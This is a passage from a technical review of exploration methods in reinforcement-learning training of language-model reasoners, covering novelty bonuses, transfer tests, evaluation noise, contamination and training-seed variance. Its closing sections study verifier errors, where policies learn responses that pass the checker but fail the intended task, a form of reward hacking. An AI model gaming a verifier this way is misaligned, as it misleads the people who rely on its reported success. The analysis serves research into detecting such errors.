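Suppose derivation succeeds 60% of the time and enumeration 10%, and the policy chooses derivation 30% of the time. The policy then succeeds 25% of the time overall, so derivation has an advantage of +0.35 and enumeration −0.15. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but its update, averaged over many large groups, still favors derivation. If a single-answer problem cuts enumeration's success rate to zero, the difference in advantage between the two choices grows from 0.5 to 0.6.

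Two further experiments support this account. One cut the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, and the other banned certain digits at certain positions. Both made derivation more common on the harder tests, although Mixed remained the most accurate policy overall.

Still, the reward depends on the chance of success, not on bits. Raising that chance from 0.1% to 0.2% provides one bit, as does raising it from 50% to 100%, but the first increase earns only 1/500 as much reward. The formula also covers only the training prompts, so, as with Tang and colleagues' templates, the reward can't distinguish a policy that still derives on longer strings from one that doesn't. The theory can explain why Mixed learns a stronger preference for derivation, but only the experiments show that this preference carries over to harder problems.

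### What this means for exploration

Mono failed to select derivation consistently when the length of the problems changed. It had already found this better strategy, and training had reinforced it, so a failure to discover it can't explain the result. The policy hadn't lost the strategy either, since it still used derivation in almost half of its responses to those problems.

Pang and Wang used a small entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.001, and no KL penalty. They did not vary entropy or any other exploration setting, so their study doesn't test the robustness hypothesis directly. They also drew only one greedy response per problem, which can't show whether a policy that guessed would have used derivation on another attempt. If it often would, repeated sampling could recover many of the lost solutions.

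Preserving more strategies may not always be the right goal. Mixed did better on the harder problems while relying more heavily on one strategy. Enumeration was the rarer strategy on the basic test, so a bonus for unusual correct responses might have reinforced it. But the two labels are coarse, and a policy that always derives its answers may do so in many different ways.

Monitoring entropy might not reveal the switch, because a model that guesses many different strings can have high entropy. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in agents, whose reasoning can stay varied on each prompt while becoming almost the same across prompts. Entropy measures only the variety on each prompt. Across the paper's experiments, it correlated weakly and negatively with final performance (−0.11 to −0.14), while a measure of how much the reasoning depended on the prompt correlated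 positively (0.39).

Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict a response's strategy from the model's hidden states. For Mono, the classifier beat a shuffled-label baseline at the very start of the reasoning, before the model had analysed the function. For Mixed, it did so only after that analysis. Mono's strategy may therefore be set before the analysis, although the classifier could also have picked up on the output length or the number of answers requested, which varied within some of the tests. If the strategy is set that early, starting Mono's response with the right equations might restore derivation, much as supplying an opening helped Zhou and Li's policies finish abandoned solutions in Countdown.

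## Trained on puzzles, tested on mathematics: exploration under a change of task

Pang and Wang's harder problems still required finding the inputs to a string function. When the task itself changes, the policy has to carry over something more general than a method for one kind of problem. The most direct test of whether exploration helps with this is *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, a May 2026 study that trained a model on logic puzzles, with and without a novelty bonus, and then tested it on olympiad mathematics. The bonus helped when the model had 32 attempts at the hardest problems. It made almost no difference to single attempts, and it left the model worse at two of the four puzzles.

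### Four puzzles and no mathematics

The study started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model trained on written examples but not yet with reinforcement learning. It solved none of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then trained two copies of the resulting model with reinforcement learning, one with the bonus and one without.

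The puzzles were Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies, in which the player fills in a grid under constraints. In Bridges, for example, the player connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges. The verifier gave partial credit for grids that were mostly right. The algorithm was Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which resembles GRPO but applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. Responses ran to about 25,000 tokens, and GRPO had been unstable at that length in pilot runs.

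Neither stage included any mathematics problems, but the model's earlier training had, so the study tests how well the model uses existing knowledge. In the imitation stage, the model also learned to copy the reasoning style of a much stronger DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek trains its reasoning models on mathematics.

### A bonus for surprising correct answers

The bonus compares correct rollouts for the same puzzle. A frozen copy of the model, saved after the imitation stage, assigns each token a surprise of −log π, where π is the probability that the copy gives the token. A rollout's novelty score s is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens. The reward for a correct rollout is then

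reward = verifier's reward + 0.1 × (s − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct rollouts in the group, and the fraction can't go beyond ±2. Wrong rollouts get no bonus.

Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct, with novelty scores of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.7. The bonus changes their rewards by −0.10, −0.03 and +0.14, so it only moves reward from conventional solutions to unusual ones. If only two rollouts are correct, one gains exactly what the other loses, however little their novelty scores differ.

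Using the top 100 tokens is plausibly useful because most tokens in a long response are routine and carry little information about the approach. The researchers also argue that a bonus averaged over all tokens would be too small to matter, because the average varies about a tenth as much between rollouts. This argument doesn't hold, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale.

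### Fewer hypotheses and less backtracking

The "vocabulary" in the study's title is a set of reasoning moves. A small classifier split each response into passages of roughly 80 to 250 tokens and gave each passage one of nine labels, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Its training labels came from two DeepSeek models, which agreed with each other 86% of the time.

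On the hard olympiad problems, plain reinforcement learning raised the number of computing passages per response from 4.6 to 8.1. Hypotheses fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per response, and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. On the training puzzles, hypotheses and backtracking had almost disappeared after 20 updates. The researchers suggest that once a policy usually picks the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives only makes the response longer. Trying alternatives is more useful on an olympiad problem, where the first approach often fails.

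With the bonus, backtracking returned to 0.41 per response and hypotheses to 1.2. One geometry problem shows how this could help. It asks for the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron, and the usual calculation gives a cosine of −7/18. That is the cosine of the obtuse angle between two vectors, but the angle between lines is by convention the acute one, with a cosine of 7/18. The policy trained without the bonus gave the obtuse angle in 14 of 32 attempts and never gave the right answer. In a successful attempt, the policy trained with the bonus used the same method and also got −7/18, but then it repeated the calculation in other coordinates and finally applied the convention.

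However, such recoveries explain few of the new solutions. On the 16 problems that only the bonus policy solved, 24 of its 512 responses were correct. Only three of those 24 contained a hypothesis and a backtrack close together, the pattern that the study uses to identify a recovery. The pattern was still about eight times as common in correct responses as in wrong ones (3 of 24 versus 8 of 488).

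### A gain at 32 attempts

The table gives pass@1 and then pass@32 in percent. OlymMATH is a set of olympiad problems with an easy and a hard part, and the hard part has 100 problems.

| Training | OlymMATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 / 16.0 | 9.4 / 34.0 | 3.2 / 33.9 |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7 / 23.0 | 27.0 / 73.1 | 14.2 / 72.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning, no bonus | 2.8 / 29.0 | 29.6 / 75.4 | 15.9 / 73.0 |
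| Then reinforcement learning, with bonus | 3.2 / 36.0 | 28.5 / 76.7 | 15.4 / 71.0 |

The rise from 29.0% to 36.0% is in pass@32. At pass@1, the bonus raised the score by 0.4 points on the hard set and lowered scores by 1.1 and 0.5 points on the other two, so someone who asks once would notice no improvement. On the two easier sets, most of the progress came from imitation, before reinforcement learning.

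The seven-point gain is also uncertain. Both policies solved 20 of the hard problems, the bonus policy alone solved 16, and the plain policy alone solved nine. If the two were equally good, the 25 problems that only one policy solved would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. The 16 that only the bonus policy solved averaged 1.5 correct responses each, so at least half were solved exactly once in 32 attempts and could easily go unsolved in another 32.

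The study's counts also vary by a few problems. It reports that the bonus policy solved 36 problems, but its totals of problems gained and lost since earlier stages imply 38 or 40. Another table lists no correct responses from the starting model, which reportedly solved 16 problems.

The bonus greatly raised accuracy on the puzzles in some cases and greatly lowered it in others. The next table gives percent accuracy on new puzzles of the sizes used in training, with one attempt per puzzle.

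| Training | Bridges | Pattern | Undead | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28.0 | 34.3 | 22.5 | 45.0 |
| No bonus | 79.5 | 53.5 | 57.0 | 65.0 |
| With bonus, step 10 | 50.0 | 56.6 | 47.0 | 80.0 |
| With bonus, step 15 | 46.0 | 66.7 | 47.0 | 67.5 |

The mathematics results for the bonus come from step 15, which the researchers chose because it did best on mathematics. At that step, accuracy was 13 points higher than the plain policy's on Pattern but 33.5 points lower on Bridges. The average over the four puzzles was 57%, compared with 64% without the bonus. Someone choosing by puzzle results alone would have picked step 10, for which the study gives no mathematics score.

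The appendix describes the plain run's 29.0% as a best-step score too, so the choice of checkpoint may not favour the bonus. But picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates both figures, and the comparison estimates only what each method can reach when a mathematics test is used to choose the checkpoint.

The policy trained with the bonus also did slightly better on other mathematics tests. OMEGA is a set of generated problems that tests several kinds of generalisation. On problems that combine two areas of mathematics, pass@32 was 56% without the bonus and 60% with it. On problems that need an unusual change of viewpoint, it was 42% without the bonus and 45% with it.

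The evidence comes from one base model and one algorithm family, and the study reports no repeated training runs. Each run took about 70 hours on eight high-end processors, which helps explain this. A smaller pilot with two puzzles and shorter responses compared the novelty bonus with an ordinary entropy bonus, and both reached a pass@32 of 28% on the hard set. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run stayed stable. The pilot had no run without a bonus, so it can't show how much either bonus helped.

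This is still a better test of the robustness hypothesis than most, because the two policies had the same starting point, training data and number of updates. It gives some support to a limited version of the hypothesis, in which the benefit appears on hard problems and after many attempts. But the policies were not equally good at the training puzzles, so they differed in more than the variety of their reasoning.

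### Mathematics policies on science questions

Other exploration papers do the reverse, training on mathematics and testing on something else. Hu and colleagues did this with DIVER, which rewards correct rollouts that differ from the others in their group. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did it with SCOPE, which repairs failed rollouts and trains on the result. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged accuracy over the same three tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The third row shows the method of Bai and colleagues, which generates rollouts from a policy with noise in its weights.

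| Method | Tests called out-of-distribution | Baseline (%) | With the method (%) | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro | 55.2 (GRPO with Clip-Higher) | 56.5 to 58.8 | None reported |
| SCOPE | The same three | 42.3 (plain reinforcement learning) | 53.4 | None reported |
| Parameter-space noise | None in the March 2026 preprint | – | – | None reported |

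The preprint by Bai and colleagues reports only mathematics benchmarks, although the conference abstract also mentions science and coding tests. Minerva comes closest to a change of subject because it includes undergraduate science. Pass@256 on Minerva was 69.1% with adjusted noise, compared with 63.2% for GRPO. Pass@2 rose by only 1.3 points, so the benefit again appears mainly after many attempts.

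The range for DIVER covers its three versions, which scored 56.5% when rewarded for varied equations, 58.4% for varied wording and 58.8% for both. For the wording version, almost two thirds of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. The advantage nearly vanished with 32 attempts per question (pass@32), at 91.6% against 91.2%. Random guessing would score higher than either with that many attempts, because these tests are multiple-choice. The published pass@k figures for GRPO on these tests are identical to those for the untrained model at every k, which looks like a copying error.

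Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of diversity without a bonus. They generated twice as many rollouts as they needed, then trained one policy on the more varied half and another on the less varied half. The policy trained on the more varied half scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on the three unfamiliar tests. This is better evidence that variety itself helps, but that policy also had more to learn from, because the share of its groups containing both passes and failures was about four percentage points higher.

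Comparing the finished policies gives a different result. The table shows two of Hu and colleagues' diversity measures, along with average accuracy on the unfamiliar tests.

| Training | Varied wording | Varied equations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 0.805 | 0.575 | 55.2 |
| DIVER, both rewards | 0.702 | 0.477 | 58.8 |
| Covariance-based entropy control | 0.549 | 0.294 | 56.0 |
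| Training for pass@k | 0.441 | 0.200 | 55.3 |

The most varied policy was the least accurate on unfamiliar tests, and the least varied one scored about the same. With Clip-Higher, entropy also rose late in training, so some of that policy's variety may have been noise. Either way, these measures of diversity don't predict how well a policy will do on a new task.

SCOPE has a much larger gain, 11.1 points, but exploration doesn't account for all of it. When at least two rollouts in a group fail, a separate model scores their reasoning step by step and finds the first mistake in the most promising one. A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, then takes the problem, the steps before that mistake and the correct answer, and writes the rest of the solution. The policy trains on its own correct steps followed by the teacher's completion.

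Much of the gain may therefore come from the teacher. LUFFY, an earlier method that adds whole solutions from a stronger model, scored 50.2% in the same comparison, achieving 7.9 points of the 11.1-point gain. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave only 44.9%, so how the policy uses the teacher's text matters too. It would help to know how well SCOPE works when the policy has to repair its own failures.

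### Whether these tests are a real shift

ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro differ from the mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning, but they are much less of a shift from the model's training as a whole, because pretraining probably included a great deal of school science and many exam questions. Training on mathematics doesn't teach a model biology, so when GRPO with Clip-Higher raised ARC-Challenge accuracy from 38.1% to 82.1%, the model must already have learned most of the answers and become better at working them out or presenting them.

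Answer format seems to affect the scores a lot. Random guessing on GPQA-Diamond would score 25%, yet Hu and colleagues report 12.2% for the untrained model. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored 2.6% after GRPO and 10.7% after DIVER. Scores this far below chance usually mean that the checker didn't find an answer in the expected format. The 8.1-point difference on GPQA-Diamond makes up most of DIVER's average gain over GRPO for this model, since ARC-Challenge rose by only 0.4 points and MMLU-Pro by 1.7.

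Hu and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 27.3% on the three tests, while Ren and colleagues report 15.4%. Both measured the same model before training, so the 12-point gap probably comes from differences in the prompt or in how answers were extracted. Hu and colleagues' baseline also scores higher than SCOPE, at 55.2% to 53.4%. The training data and response limits differ, but an improvement within one paper is clearly weak evidence of how its method ranks against the other paper's.

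These results are evidence that training on mathematics doesn't ruin a policy for other subjects, and may help it use its existing knowledge. They are weak evidence that exploration makes reasoning more robust. A better evaluation would report how many responses had no readable answer and compare accuracy on the rest. The hard olympiad problems avoid part of this difficulty because they have no answer options to guess from.

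### Exploring within one response, and reasoning that others can finish

A policy can also explore by trying several ideas within a single response, as the puzzle-trained policy did when it rechecked the tetrahedron. Setlur and colleagues, in *e3* (ICLR 2026), train a model to do this and report that it keeps improving when allowed longer responses than in training. They test longer responses on the same kind of problem, so the result is better evidence about harder problems than about new tasks.

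Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, aim for robustness without rewarding novelty at all. Their method, RLTR, cuts off a response at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and asks a smaller, frozen model to finish it. Leaving aside a reward for formatting,

reward = 0.1 × (own answer correct) + 1.0 × (other model's answer correct).

The idea is that reasoning is less likely to depend on one policy's quirks if another model can continue it. Oddly, though, the weights give 1.0 to a response with a wrong final answer if the other model recovers from it, but only 0.1 to a correct response that the other model can't finish. If the response is cut late, the text kept may also contain the answer, which makes the other model's task trivial.

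The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 problems from MATH. They call every test except MATH-500 out-of-distribution, although only GPQA covers subjects other than mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Plain RLVR | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
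| AMC23 | 46.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

RLTR's advantage over plain RLVR is larger on three of the four unfamiliar tests than on MATH-500. RLTR also kept pass@64 on MATH-500 at 95.0%, close to the untrained model's 95.2%, while plain RLVR lowered it to 92.2%. A method can apparently preserve breadth and improve transfer without a diversity bonus. The figures are averages over three rounds of sampling, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

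RLTR did less well with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers tested only on MATH-500. RLTR's accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% for plain RLVR. But when each model's most common answer in 64 attempts counted as its response, RLTR scored higher, with 63.4% to 59.8%.

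## How far the reported gains can be trusted

Many of the gains described so far amount to two or three AIME problems out of 30. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such scores vary when the model stays the same. Nine public reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were run 20 times on each of AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH500. Each run used a different evaluation seed, the number that fixes the random choices made while sampling answers.

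On the two small tests, with 30 and 40 problems, pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but 15 points is too large to be one. With one independent attempt per problem, the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The paper's table of re-evaluated models mostly shows standard deviations of 3 to 6 points for AIME 2024, so 15 points is probably the gap between a lucky run and an unlucky one.

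Other evaluation details mattered about as much. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same 1.5B model on five computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, and changing the evaluation software lowered one 7B model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

### What survived re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same software and hardware, using the best sampling settings for each model. The table gives some of the resulting pass@1 scores in percent, averaged over ten evaluation seeds for AIME and three for MATH500.

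| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

Of the models trained by reinforcement learning from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved clearly on MATH500, but their gains of 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025.

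The paper is too strict in one respect. Its opening figure compares average gains with the spread of single runs, but an average over ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors by the paper's numbers, yet the paper counts it as no significant improvement. That gain may still be due to chance, since STILL-3 gained less than two points on AIME 2025 and AMC23.

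Tu and colleagues compared 14 published results with their own standardized runs, which gave lower scores in eight cases and higher scores in six. Open-RS3 fell furthest, from a reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 30.9%, while a 32B model trained with DAPO rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. Some of the differences arise because the published figures did not all average over the same number of attempts.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also looked for diversity collapse and found no consistent sign of it, but they tested only up to ten attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, and on AMC23 DeepScaleR went from 6.1 points ahead to 1.7 behind. These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

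### Baselines that start too low

A gain can also look larger than it is when the starting score is measured too low. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most understated the untrained model's accuracy. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They suspect that the low starting scores came from unsuitable prompt formats, poor extraction of answers, short response limits and badly chosen temperatures.

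One of the seven papers reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model without any training. About 15 of the 21 points might therefore come from learning to handle the test's format. But the trained model might score higher under the better evaluation too, so a fair comparison requires testing both models with the same evaluation.

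Learning the format is less likely to inflate an exploration method's reported gain over GRPO, because GRPO learns the format too. But a weak GRPO run can also make the gain look too large, as in the Qwen2.5-7B comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

### Test problems seen in pretraining

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly, so skill at guessing how a problem continues is unlikely to explain its success on MATH500.

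Newer Qwen models show the same pattern of contamination. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of MATH500 problems when given only the first 80% of each problem's text. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

To remove the effect of memorization, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, although they had helped on MATH500. Contamination therefore probably explains at least part of the success of random rewards, though Chen, Li and colleagues argue that it isn't the only cause.

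Contamination doesn't automatically favour either of two policies trained from the same base model. It could favour the one that recalls memorised answers more readily, and it probably inflates pass@k at large k, where a memorised answer needs to appear only once. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from their first 60%, and none from AIME 2025. Contamination may therefore be another reason, besides response length, why the weight noise of Bai and colleagues helped more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

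Uncontaminated benchmarks can still be uninformative. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a benchmark's training problems gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test problems. They conclude that such benchmarks can no longer separate better methods from worse ones. The models struggled when the problems changed in distribution, difficulty or premises, so the similar scores do not show that they generalise well.

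### What 30 problems can show

AIME 2024 is a sample of the problems that someone might want solved. Another 30 of the same kind would give a different score, even if nobody sampled any randomness from the model. If the policy solves problem i with probability pᵢ and gets m attempts at each of n problems, the standard error of its average score is

SE = √( (B + W/m) / n ),

where B is the variance of pᵢ between problems and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within a problem.

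The standard error of a benchmark score depends on B + W/m, where B is the variance in success rate between problems, W is the average variance between attempts at the same problem, and m is the number of attempts per problem. At 50% accuracy, B + W is always 0.25, so one attempt at each of 30 problems gives a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. More attempts per problem reduce only W/m. If the policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, W is zero, and a thousand attempts per problem leave the error at 9.1 points. If it solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, B is 0.16, and 64 attempts per problem lower the error only to 7.3 points.

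Rerunning an evaluation with different seeds measures only the variation in scores that comes from W. In the 90-and-10 example, scores from repeated single-attempt runs on the same 30 problems would have a standard deviation of √(0.09/30), or 5.5 points, close to what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the distilled DeepSeek models. Averaging over many seeds removes this variation, but the small error bar that results can make the score seem a more precise estimate of performance on other problems than it is.

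Comparing two policies on the same problems gives a more precise estimate of the gain, because a hard problem is usually hard for both. Suppose a new method raises the success rate by an average of 4 points across 30 problems, and this change has a standard deviation of 10 points from problem to problem. With many attempts at each problem, the standard error of the gain is 10/√30, or 1.8 points. Each score alone has a standard error of 7.3 points, so treating the two as if they came from separate sets of problems would give the gain a standard error of √2 × 7.3, or 10.3 points, which is too large to detect a 4-point gain.

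A paired test is less likely to detect a gain when the method helps a lot on a few problems and hurts on others. If one policy solves four AIME problems that the other misses, and misses one that the other solves, its net gain is three problems out of 30, or ten percentage points. If each of those five problems were equally likely to favor either policy, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time.

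### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

A claim about a training method concerns all the policies the method might produce, but an error bar from repeated sampling describes only one of them. The policy depends on the training seed, which affects things like the order of the problems and the rollouts sampled during training, so even unlimited testing of one policy can't show whether a second run would turn out the same. This also limits the negative findings, because Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published checkpoints. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about Open-RS3 than about the method that produced it.

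*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) presents Cue-GRPO, a method that shifts credit towards rarer correct solutions. The table shows AIME scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent, with GRPO first and Cue-GRPO second.

| Training seed | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 → 8.3 | 43.3 → 46.7 |
| 42 (main experiment) | 7.6 → 8.6 | 47.8 → 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 → 8.2 | 44.4 → 46.7 |

Of the three runs, only the one with seed 42 suggests that the method improves ordinary accuracy. The gain at pass@256 appears in all three, though it is largest in the run chosen for the paper's main results. All three runs used the same AIME problems, so the additional runs provide no further evidence that the gains would hold on new problems.

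How much scores vary between training runs depends on the test. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 49.5% to 50.2% over six benchmarks, while their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found much more variation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they used imitation to train a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on a 1,000-question test was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a bigger range than any effect of data or recipe they had been studying.

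Their paper also gives a rule for how many training runs each method needs. To detect a true difference Δ nine times out of ten at the usual 5% level,

runs per method ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 3.2 points needs about 40 runs per method. Averages over several benchmarks need far fewer. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a σ of about 0.46 points for GRPO with a 1.5B model, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. At that level, five runs per method should detect a one-point gain. These estimates of σ come from three runs each, so they are rough.

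With such a small σ, three runs can be enough to detect a two-point effect. VEPO, the entropy-based method in *The Illusion of Diversity*, beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six pairs of runs. Its lead over a stronger rival at pass@32 was only 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) also compared its method with DAPO over three seeds and found gains of 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points. Because there are only three differences, the 95% interval for the average gain is wide, from 1.6 to 4.7 points.

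Counting test questions instead of training runs can make a result look far more certain. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) trained vision-language models with noise that diversifies their rollouts, and found gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points on two training seeds. Pooling 21,342 question-level records gave a p-value of 0.00027. This is strong evidence that these particular checkpoints differ, but each method still had only two training runs, which the paper warns against treating as a distribution.

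### What the exploration studies leave out

The table shows how six of the main exploration studies were set up. A shifted test changes the task or measures abilities outside the training reward.

| Study | Models | Training runs per method | Compute compared with baseline | Treatment of the baseline | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | Same number of updates | GRPO's best and last checkpoints | No |
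| Tuyls and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | Steps take 1.37 times as long | AIME checkpoint picked on the test problems | No |
| Lee and colleagues (retest of DIVER) | Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | Same number of steps | Plain GRPO, also trained for longer | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-4B | No repeats reported | About 8% more time with adjusted noise | Several training temperatures tried | Science and coding, in the conference abstract |
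| Punjwani and Goldblum | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, Ministral-3-3B | 3 in the sweep of bonus weights | Same number of updates, plus imitation | Best of three algorithms, and a longer run | Knowledge, logic, instructions |
| *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* | OLMo3-7B | No repeats reported | Same number of updates | Best step picked on the mathematics test | Puzzles to mathematics |

The three studies that repeated their main comparison tested only ordinary mathematics, and the study designed to test a change of task trained each policy only once. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* comes closer to combining repetition with shifted inputs, with two training seeds and tests outside the training distribution, but it covers vision-language models. Every model in the table has at most 8 billion parameters, and four of the six studies got all or most of their results from Qwen models.

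Papers also rarely tune the baseline as much as the new method. A new method adds settings, such as the weight of a bonus, and searching over them gives it several chances to do well. The baseline needs a similarly large search over its own settings, such as the learning rate or the clipping limit. *The Illusion of Diversity* gave VEPO and a simplified version of VEPO the same tuning budget. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) is a useful example of how to report noise. It ran six methods with three training seeds each and reported the variation from evaluation sampling separately.

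### Errors that the verifier accepts

All of these checks assume that a response marked correct is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies accepted errors, which are responses that pass the verifier but fail the intended task. For example, a program might pass every available test but fail on an input the tests don't cover.

Accepted errors can spread in the same way as a dominant solution method. Take a policy that chooses between a correct response, with probability g, an accepted error, with probability h, and a rejected response. Each choice has its own logit. The verifier gives the first two the same reward, so their logits rise in proportion to g and h, and

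rate of change of log(h/g) = (1 − g − h) × (h − g),

up to a constant. The more common of the two gains ground. If the policy starts with 20% correct responses and 10% accepted errors, training favours the correct ones. If it starts the other way round, the errors win, and the pass rate rises in both cases.

A real network shares weights between responses, which can help rare errors. In the general case, Moya and colleagues show that errors become a larger share of accepted responses when

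(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here q is the current share of errors among accepted responses, and each s is the direction in weight space that makes one group of responses more likely, either correct responses (G), accepted errors (H) or rejected responses (N). The second term is never negative and, for fixed directions, grows with q. The first is positive when an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. In the three-choice policy the terms are −1 and 2q, so the share of errors among accepted responses grows only when it is already above half. With shared weights, the threshold can be lower. In a small simulation that started with q at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, while the verifier's reward kept rising.

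Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint in which those two were right and earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. This result was easy to produce because the researchers had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of responses were errors that the verifier accepted. The experiment shows that training can reinforce such errors, but not how often this happens in practice.

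A monitor that uses only the training log can't detect wrong responses that were accepted as correct, because the prompts, responses, rewards and updates would be identical if every accepted response were correct. To find the errors, someone has to check some accepted responses independently. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of them and used the results to make the wrong ones less likely, accuracy reached 95.2%.

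Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied a more realistic flaw by training 7B and 32B models on programming problems with some of the larger tests removed. Models trained with looser tests more often wrote programs that exceeded the time or memory limit in the full test suite. Stricter tests reduced those failures but led to more wrong answers and crashes on hard problems. The share of problems solved hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

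### Whether exploration bonuses raise the risk

None of the studies in the table varied both the exploration bonus and the quality of the verifier, so the effect of one on the other is unknown. Their safeguards are mostly meant to stop the policy from exploiting the bonus, which is a different problem. For example, Punjwani and Goldblum give the bonus only to accepted responses, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts still receives it. The closest evidence comes from the same study, where the bonus tended to weaken the link between an explorer's reasoning and its answer.

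An exploration bonus could help or hurt. Suppose the verifier accepts three of eight rollouts, the two most probable and the least probable. The first two are correct, but the third reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel. Plain GRPO gives all three an advantage of 1.29. The unlikeliness reward of He and colleagues gives the correct ones 1.07 and 1.15, and the flawed one 1.61. Such errors are very unlikely in the formal proofs they studied, but checking only the final answer can't rule them out.

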